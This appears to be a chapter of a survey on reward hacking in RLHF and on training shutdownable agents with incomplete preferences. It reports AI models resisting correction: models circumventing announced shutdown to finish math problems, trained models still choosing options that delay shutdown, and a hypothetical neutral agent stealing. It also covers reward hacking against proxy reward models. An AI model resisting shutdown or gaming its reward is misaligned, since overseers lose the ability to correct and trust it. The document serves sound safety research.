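Nobody can write down a reward function for good chatbot answers, so developers train one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey, describes the usual steps. A language model first learns to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the preferred one tends to score higher. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted chance of about 73 percent of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to about 88 percent. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty proportional to the *KL divergence* keeps it close to a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this step. The KL divergence is 0 when each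 answer is as likely from one model as from the other, and it grows as those probabilities move apart.

### How the learned score drifts

To see where such training goes wrong, researchers need to know how people would have judged every answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They train a smaller proxy model on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimize a language model against the proxy. Every answer gets a score from both reward models.

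One way to optimize is *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows the formula

d(α − βd)

where α measures how fast the gain starts and β how fast it wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, which corresponds to four times the KL divergence at the peak. For the proxy's own score, the fitted β is much lower, so that score keeps rising while the gold score falls. This is a Goodhart failure that researchers can reproduce at will.

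Collecting more comparisons only slightly increases the gain from optimizing a reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By this law, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 11 percent. The logarithm appears because training amounts to picking the best of the compared answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as n grows. In the paper's mathematical model, this limit applies however a developer uses the comparisons, so using a set of reward models does not avoid it.

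### What the set represents

Since 2023, researchers have tried replacing the single reward model with an *ensemble* of several models trained on the same comparisons. The models disagree because they start from different random seeds and are trained on limited data. Each one estimates the same function, which exists in these experiments because the gold model gives every answer an exact score.

The town's u1 and u2 are not guesses of this kind, and training on forced choices can hide their disagreement, as in Benavoli and colleagues' model. If half the residents choose plan A over the default, N, and half choose N, every reward model trained on these answers gives A and N about the same score, so the ensemble indicates a tie even though the town has a preference gap.

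So the experiments can test whether caution prevents Goodhart failures when every function in the set may be wrong, but they cannot show whether an agent handles unsettled values properly, because training removes the gaps in those values before the set exists. Training a separate reward model on each group's answers would come closer to the town's case.

### Ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores into one:

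- the mean;
- the lowest score, which is maximin applied to each answer;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalizes answers on which the members disagree.

The experiments used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, the gold score never declined when answers were selected by the lowest score in the set or with the variance penalty. When they were selected by the mean score, it declined if 25 percent of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, both cautious rules reduced the decline, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

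Ensembles multiply the compute needed to train and run reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and three separate output layers. When scored by a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters, it did about as well as three full models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both outperformed a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all members of an ensemble made similar errors.

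A small example shows why no rule for combining scores can fix this. Suppose the people who compared answers slightly overrated long ones, and five reward models each learned to give long answers 3 undeserved points. Each model also has its own error of up to 1 point in either direction. Taking the lowest score still leaves long answers with at least 2 undeserved points. The variance penalty depends only on the models' individual errors, so it does not correct for the 3 points they share. The council has the same problem when u1 and u2 both leave out the floods.

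### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who may give the ensemble's members unequal weights in order to lower an answer's score. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The worst score the adversary can achieve is

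−β log(average of exp(−r/β))

where r runs over the members' scores. A very large β makes changing the weights too expensive, and the result is the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary puts all the weight on the most critical member, and the result is the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with a definite value for λ.

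Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten models, of which eight like an answer and two object. If the eight give it 3 points and the two give it −1, the mean is 2.2, and the formulas give:

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

In the last row, the variance penalty puts the score far below −1, the lowest score any member gave. The paper still recommends this penalty for small ensembles because they have too few scores to estimate anything more detailed. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent.

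Uncertainty does not have to lower a score. A Bayesian derivation leads to the same formula with both minus signs removed. At β = 1, this version gives the disputed answer 2.78, which is above the mean. Penalizing uncertainty is therefore an extra assumption, which Hahami and colleagues justify by the danger of reward hacking. The paper contains no experiments.

### Uncertainty without an ensemble

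An algorithm can also build its set around a single reward model, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training reinforces an answer if it scores above the average of a group of sampled answers, and suppresses it if it scores below. If the reward model gets the sign of this difference wrong, training makes the language model worse. Their set contains every reward model whose last-layer weights lie within a distance ε of the learned model's. An answer's sign can flip within the set if its lead over the average, divided by how unusual the answer looks to the reward model, is less than ε.

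For example, suppose one answer leads by 0.6, another leads by 0.1, and both lie 2 units from the group's average in the network's internal representation. With ε = 0.1, the worst case subtracts 0.2 from each lead. The first answer still counts as good, at 0.4, but the second now counts as slightly bad, at −0.1. With a gold model as the judge, this method won more often than its rivals, including an ensemble with a variance penalty, in most settings on a summarization task and a general chat task.

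The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) comes closest to the town's problem because it gives a reward less weight when human judges disagree about it or when the agent's own estimates disagree. In small grid worlds, it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent compared with nine other algorithms. However, the judges were three simulated annotators, and the method treats their disagreement as noise. It shrinks a disputed reward, so a large enough one can still outweigh the objections, whereas the test of unanimous improvement would give the objectors a veto. It also assumes that rewards are most wrong where judges and estimates disagree most, which is false for the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

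### Correlated proxies

Another approach starts from the behavior a designer had in mind. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that people choose a proxy because it correlates with their goal in familiar situations. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

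The town's plans show that optimizing a proxy can give a bad result even when the proxy correlates highly with the true objective. Suppose earlier planners chose N, E and D equally often. Across those three plans, the correlation between u1 and u2 is 0.999, so someone who cared only about homes could reasonably use u2 as a proxy. But optimizing u2 over all six plans leads to B, which scores 2 on u1, below the earlier planners' average of 4.2.

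Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximize the proxy minus a penalty:

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²

Here J is a policy's average reward, and χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy frequencies are from the reference policy's. The weight λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The usual KL penalty compares only the actions taken in each state, so it can miss large changes in which states the policy visits. For example, a driver who takes one wrong exit may spend the rest of the trip on unfamiliar roads. The method, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four settings, including language model training.

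### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to the set of all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. The set is infinite, but its worst member has an exact formula. The paper derives it with Lagrange multipliers, and a geometric argument gives the same result:

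1. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled proxy P.
2. Every reward in the set then equals rP + √(1 − r²)W, where W also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The adversary may choose W.
3. Let L be how often the new policy visits each state and action, divided by how often the reference policy does. L − 1 splits into a part proportional to P and a remainder. The first part has size a, the new policy's average score on P. The remainder has size √(χ² − a²).
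4. The adversary does the most damage by choosing W to point in exactly the opposite direction to the remainder.

The new policy's guaranteed gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is therefore

r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²)

If the true reward is in the set, the real gain is at least this large. In the town, with u2 as the proxy and u1 as the true reward, always building D has a = 1.28 and χ² = 2. The guaranteed gain on u1 is 0.26 points, and the real gain is 0.27.

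The guarantee has a *support condition*, which is that the new policy may do only things that the reference policy sometimes does. The correlation doesn't limit how bad the reward may be for anything else. If the earlier planners never removed the river wall, the worst case for plan C is arbitrarily bad, and the assistant rejects C although nobody has written down the flood reading. So the reference policy can supply information that an admissible set leaves out. But the support condition also rules out every good plan that no earlier planner tried. Rare behavior carries a large penalty too. Always doing something that the reference policy does with probability q gives a χ² of 1/q − 1, so if q is one in 10,000, the penalty can be up to about 100 standard deviations.

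### Why a small r favors the reference policy

The guaranteed gain is positive only if a/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). The left side measures how closely the change in behavior follows the proxy, with 1 for a perfect match. The match must exceed 0.44 at r = 0.9, 0.92 at r = 0.4 and 0.995 at r = 0.1. Always building D has a match of 0.90, so it has a guaranteed gain only if r is above 0.43.

The town can do better by randomizing. Building D 70 percent of the time and E 30 percent follows the proxy exactly, so it keeps a guaranteed gain at every r, although at r = 0.1 this is only 0.09 standard deviations. A policy that drives cars or writes answers can rarely adjust its behavior so precisely. Without that precision, almost any change has a negative guaranteed gain when r is small, so the best choice is to stay with the reference policy, which always scores 0. A larger uncertainty set similarly affected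 the town's choice of weights, pushing it towards more cautious plans.

ORPO's penalty leads to the same condition, so both methods identify the same policies as having a guaranteed gain. They rank those policies differently because ORPO also penalizes the part of the change that follows the proxy.

### Worst-case scores and the intended task

Liu and colleagues tested their max-min method in five environments. In each one, the policy trained on a flawed proxy:

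- *Traffic*: self-driving cars merge onto a highway, and the proxy counts speed instead of commute time.
- *Pandemic*: a government sets lockdown rules, and the proxy ignores political cost.
- *Glucose*: a program doses insulin, and the proxy counts the patient's expected costs instead of health risk.
- *Tomato*: an agent waters plants, and the proxy pays a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- *Chatbot*: the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward comes from one with 8 billion.

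| Environment and r | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic, 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose, 0.9 (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato, 0.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
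| Chatbot, 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method is trained to maximize the worst-case score, and it has the better one in every row. On the intended task, ORPO does better in three environments. The max-min method does slightly better in Glucose and better by a wider margin in Pandemic, where ORPO hacked the reward, scoring above the reference policy on the proxy reward but below it on the true reward.

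Part of the difference comes from a better estimate of L. Both methods estimate L with a classifier that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart, and the original ORPO program hardly trained it. When Liu and colleagues trained it properly, ORPO's true reward rose to −11.06 in Pandemic and −48.3 in Glucose, almost the same as the max-min method's, but fell in Traffic and Tomato.

The worst-case scores are hard to interpret. A loss of 19,600 standard deviations requires a reward function that punishes some very rare behavior extremely heavily, so a score like this mostly measures distance from the reference policy. Every score in the last two columns is also below 0, the reference policy's score. An exact solution could never score below 0, because the reference policy is one of the candidates. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training even started from the reference policy. The formula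 therefore doesn't guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference policy, although most of them did. Errors in estimating L are a likely cause. The paper's bound on these errors shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

To exclude absurd rewards, Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the set to weighted sums of the proxy's features. This version came close to ORPO's true reward in Traffic (−675) and had the best true reward of all in Pandemic (−9.9). Its worst-case score in Pandemic was 0.65 over weightings of the proxy's features, but −0.17 when the set also included political cost, which the proxy omitted.

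In the chatbot test, an ensemble of five reward models reached a true reward of 16.12, barely above the reference policy's. The ensemble was weak because its members differed only in the final stage of training and the researchers averaged their scores. The result doesn't show how a more varied ensemble with a cautious rule for combining scores would have done.

The max-min method is sensitive to r, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. These policies earned more true reward than the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4 in Traffic, from 0.2 to 0.6 in Tomato, and from 0.7 to 0.9 in Pandemic and Glucose. A small r should in theory keep a policy near the reference, but the policies trained at r = 0.1 did much worse than the reference in all four environments. In Tomato, the true reward fell from 6.0 to 0.1.

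The researchers suggest either choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all values of r or estimating r from a sample of cases whose true reward is known. With 100 such cases and an estimated correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63, which is wider than the range of r that worked in Traffic.

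## 2023 to 2026: AI agents and language models with incomplete preferences

Training on one reward model or a set of them closes preference gaps because every answer ends up with a single score. Elliott Thornley, whose rule about refused options protects agents with incomplete preferences from bad trades, proposes deliberately training gaps into an agent. These gaps would concern only how long the agent runs before people shut it down. He wants the agent to allow shutdown even if its other preferences are badly wrong.

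### Preferences only between equal lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a possible life of an agent a *trajectory*. Two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps. An agent satisfies *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) if:

1. it has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories, and
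2. it lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories.

"Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

An agent with complete preferences is neutral between a short trajectory and a long one only if it values them exactly equally, so the smallest improvement to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Under POST, no improvement gives the agent that reason, because it never prefers a long trajectory to a short one. The town, by contrast, can rank plans C and D once C gains 1.5 points on u2.

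### Why the agent would not resist at random

Thornley argues that choosing at random between short and long lives need not make an agent resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between lives of guaranteed length. Whatever it does, it might run for one more step or for a thousand, so its options are gambles over the same set of lengths with different probabilities.

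In one of his examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life much more likely:

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes after step 1 | Paperclips if shutdown comes after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

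An ordinary optimizer resists shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows shutdown because it satisfies *Neutrality*. If X is at least as good as Y given each possible trajectory length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X. This rule is the test of unanimous improvement with one utility function for each length.

The proof assumes that an agent with no preference between lengths will not spend resources to make one length more likely than another. Similarly, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick a customer's flavor, a customer with no preference among the flavors will not bribe the staff to bias the wheel. Thornley expects competent agents to meet this condition because ordinary training would correct an agent that wasted resources in this way. The theorem therefore depends on a prediction about training.

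Neutrality also falls outside the multi-utility theorem of Dubra and colleagues. A set of utility functions that left all lengths unranked would also leave the two options in the table unranked, because some function in the set would value a long life enough to favor resisting. The agent might then resist at random. Neutrality ranks the options, but it violates independence, one of the theorem's three conditions. As a result, a neutral agent may build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if some news turns out to be good, even though the agent itself would not resist after hearing the news. Thornley thinks the cost of such arrangements will make them rare.

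Resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals, so some way of allowing shutdown is nearly always better by this test. Thornley discusses two kinds of exception. An agent may block shutdown by accident, for instance by building its factory on top of the only off button. It may also treat its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to achieve more over a long life.

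### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality does not determine the choice between two options when one is better for an early shutdown and the other is better for a later one. Suppose an agent manages a user's money and can choose *Exploit* or *Invest*. Exploit earns $1 in the first step and nothing in the second, while Invest earns nothing in the first and $3 in the second. Exploit is better if shutdown comes after the first step, and Invest is better if it comes after the second.

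Thornley proves that a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, follows from Neutrality, transitivity, a weak form of independence and a way of putting different lengths on a common scale. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of X given that shutdown comes after l steps. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent always chooses X whenever

sum over l of u_l(X) > sum over l of u_l(Y)

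Here Exploit has 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest has 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the formula. The proof runs as follows for this example, writing the utilities for a short and a long life as a pair:

1. Exploit is (1, 1) and Invest is (0, 3). Take a gamble A with equal chances of both lengths and utilities (0, 2.5). Invest is better than A by Neutrality, since it is as good for a short life and better for a long one.
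2. Move 1.2 points in A from the long life to the short one, which gives (1.2, 1.3). The agent is indifferent to this change because the common scale makes the gain and the loss equal.
3. The new gamble is better than Exploit at both lengths, so Neutrality ranks it above Exploit.
4. By transitivity, Invest is better than Exploit.

The common scale is an exchange rate between payoffs in lives of different lengths. The designer sets it by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles, such as a chance of an extra dollar in a short life and an equal chance of an extra dollar in a long one. The trained agent therefore maximizes a weighted sum and has a complete ranking of the options it actually faces. It behaves like an ordinary optimizer that is certain it cannot affect how long it will run.

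This lets people switch the agent off and retrain it, but it does not prevent Goodhart failures. If the agent's utility functions are poor proxies, it will exploit them as any optimizer would.

### A reward that discounts repeated lengths

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in *gridworlds*, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. Each map has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays a series of rounds on the same map, and in round i a coin of value c earns

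λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a life of the chosen length.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. In the second round, repeating the first round's length multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. The agent cannot remember what it did before, so it cannot plan to alternate. If it always picks the same length, the factor is always 0.95. If it picks each length with probability one half, the factor averages slightly more than 1. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes this reward over two or more rounds chooses each length with equal probability and collects as many coins as possible in each.

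They score agents on two measures. *Neutrality* (the score, not the condition of the same name) is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. *Usefulness* is the share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have collected within the length it chose.

In the main gridworld, an agent trained in the ordinary way to collect coins pressed the button almost every time. Agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time and learned to collect coins about as quickly. The new reward was also robust to errors in m. When the researchers left out the division by m and varied one length's coin value from a tenth to ten times the other's, neutrality stayed above 0.5, so the agent still chose the less common length at least 11 percent of the time.

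### Larger agents and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) went beyond a table of learned choices for one map. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. A later version of the study added two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question for the language models offered a good and a bad option for a short run and a good and a bad option for a long one. The test used 500 questions about kinds of task absent from training.

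| Agent | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: new reward | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner, one map | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new maps | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new maps | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The gridworld agents with incomplete preferences were compared with agents trained on an ordinary reward, and the language models with the same models before training. The ordinary agents did better on the training maps, but the agents with incomplete preferences were more useful on new maps. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that random choices kept those agents from memorizing the training maps.

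These scores show that the training produced random choices between lengths. To test whether it also produced Neutrality, as the theory predicts, the researchers gave the language models 500 questions with an option that made a longer run more likely. Choosing this option raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length, as resisting does in the paperclip example. The average probability of choosing it fell from 0.62 before the training to 0.30 after it for Qwen, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. The share of questions on which it was the model's most likely answer fell from 59 percent to under 1 percent for Qwen, and from 53 percent to zero for Llama.

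The training moved the models towards Neutrality without reaching it. A neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence when it is shut down, but the trained Qwen model, when sampling its answers, would still do so about three times in ten. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so left its score unchanged or raised it at every length, so it may have learned partly to avoid the topic of shutdown. Both models are small and long superseded, and the tests were multiple-choice questions. The experiments did not test the method on an agent doing real work with real means of resisting shutdown.

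### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents forgo gains from running longer. On one of Cullen and colleagues' maps, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short life, or a coin worth 4 if it presses a button to live longer. An ordinary agent collects 4, while a neutral agent picks one of the two at random, with equal odds, and collects 3 on average. Both score 1 for usefulness, because the measure compares each agent only with others that lived as long. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and still score 1.

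Thorstad points out that the loss can therefore grow without limit. With two lengths, however, an evenly neutral agent always collects at least half as much as the best policy.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who argues against paying taxes. The person reasons that they will wish they had kept the money whether or not they go to jail, so they should not pay. The person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores its influence on the length of its life.

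Thornley (2025) answers part of this objection in advance. The coin tosses occur on maps where the agent knows exactly how long each choice lets it run. In the wider world, the agent follows Neutrality+ and can invest for the long term. Thornley also denies that the agent reasons badly, because the tax-dodger prefers paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no preference between a long life and a short one.

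But the agent's owner may well have that preference, and Thornley concedes that the owner can lose a great deal. In his example, an agent can earn $1 by honest work or $2 by theft. The agent is shut down after the first step 99 percent of the time if it steals and 1 percent of the time if it works. If it survives, it earns another $100. Work brings in $100 on average and theft $3, but theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and train it to dislike theft, but that corrects mistakes one at a time, after the agent has made them.

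Whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents without it are to resist shutdown. Thorstad considers the evidence for such resistance thin. In the experiment he discusses at most length, the three most capable of 13 models got around an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials to finish a list of math problems. After an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, the rate was 0 percent for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in the three models they tested. Thornley, however, intends neutrality as a third line of defense, for agents that have learned neither to do what people want nor to respect requests to stop.

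### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

Benavoli and colleagues study incomplete preferences in the people an agent serves, rather than in the agent itself, as Thornley does. In their game, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then lets it act or switches it off.

A small version of the game shows why a robot that is certain of its estimates never gains by deferring to someone who seems to make mistakes. Suppose the robot is certain that plan A is 1 point better for the council than the default, N, and expects the council to approve A 84 percent of the time. Acting is worth 1 point and deferring 0.84, so it acts. If it is certain that A is 1 point worse and expects the council to approve it by mistake 16 percent of the time, deferring is worth −0.16 and doing nothing is worth 0, so it does nothing. If the robot instead thinks A is equally likely to be 3 points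 better or 3 points worse, with the same approval rates, acting is worth 0 on average. Deferring is worth 1.02, because the council usually knows which case holds, so the robot defers.

The proof then applies this to forced choices between incomparable options, where a learner interprets reversals as mistakes. The council that picks A over N 84 percent of the time may have made no mistakes, but the robot counts the other 16 percent of its choices as errors and gives the council's veto less weight.

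Preference gaps also violate *negative transitivity*, a rule that complete rankings obey. Under this rule, if x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. But the slightly improved version of C is not better than D, and D is not better than C, yet the improved version is better than C.

Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. With enough of them, a standard reward model accurately learns that A has an 84 percent chance of beating N, and it records this as a lead of about 1.7 points. That number doesn't show the council's loss of 4 points of open land. Letting people report that two options are incomparable would not be enough by itself, because a single score per option cannot represent that answer.

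Unlike Thornley, Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction to shut down strict priority over every other goal, so no amount of success at a task can outweigh it. Such a ranking can be complete, but it violates the continuity condition of the multi-utility theorem. The robot must learn that people's preference about shutdown changes with what they ask for, which they consider hard to learn from preference data. Taken literally, the approach would also make the robot sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce a tiny risk of disobeying.

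### Whether language models recognize a gap

An assistant that acts for people also has to notice when their stated preferences leave a question open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have since superseded the first three. The researchers gave each model people's rankings of items, sometimes 100 or more, and asked about an item's rank, which of two items someone preferred, or how many people preferred one item to another. Some questions had a definite answer, and for others the only correct answer was that the rankings did not settle it.

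All four models did much worse on the open questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when the model only had to notice that an item was missing from a list, and largest for comparisons where nothing was missing and the model had to work out that no answer followed. The scoring counted a definite answer as wrong even if the model named the assumption behind it, but counting those answers as right barely changed the result.

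The clearest pattern involved bundles of items. Suppose someone ranks four items from first to fourth. A bundle of the first and third is better than a bundle of the second and fourth, because the first is better than the second and the third is better than the fourth. A bundle of the first and fourth is incomparable with a bundle of the second and third. This is again a test of unanimity, because one bundle is at least as good as another exactly when its total is at least as high under every assignment of positive points to the items that fits the ranking.

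The models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They usually didn't mention that they had assumed anything. In effect, they used one extreme utility function from the set, in which the top item is worth more than all the lower items combined.

In another task, the models saw a list of comparisons and had to find out whether a chain of them connected two items. Claude and Gemini tended to rank the two items even when no chain connected them, for example by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and called connected pairs incomparable, which partly explains their good scores on open questions.

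Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognize when information was missing, but Claude chose it even for questions that had an answer. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar problem in tasks that required a matching between two groups. When the models could report that no valid matching existed, they identified more of the impossible cases but also declared possible ones impossible. An assistant with this habit would fail to choose even when people's preferences determine the choice.

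### Several orderings in one model

Language models' own choices may also not fit a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models choose between every pair of 50 items on four tasks. Two tasks were factual, comparing the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the other two, the models chose which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels of the options.

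The choices often formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random errors around a single ranking could produce some cycles, but under any model of that kind, if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as x beats y or y beats z, whichever is more frequent. In nearly every case, the observed violations were too large for such errors to explain, even with fixed wording and order.

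A mixture of consistent rankings can produce circles. If a model follows one of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy with equal chances, it chooses x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures like this to the choices and calculated the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight:

| Model | Runaway car | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
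|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

\* The statistical fit did not converge well.

For human choices about the runaway car, the figure was 2.57. The mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. The highest figures may be less reliable, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but not five. The table also includes Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, which newer versions have replaced. The newer Qwen needs fewer rankings for the factual tasks, and the newer Gemma needs more for jokes.

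Chawla and colleagues interpret the mixtures as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives that the models absorbed from millions of writers. A user who asks once gets an answer from one of these perspectives, so a ranking averaged over many answers may not describe any single conversation.

The factual tasks complicate this interpretation. US cities have one correct order by population, so the nearly five rankings fitted to OLMo on that task cannot represent different values. They more likely reflect patchy knowledge or different ways of guessing. The same may be true of some rankings fitted to the jokes and the moral dilemmas. The experiment also forced a choice every time, so no model could answer that two options were incomparable. For cities, a researcher could give the model a census table and see whether the extra rankings disappear, but no such table exists for a moral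 dilemma like the runaway car.
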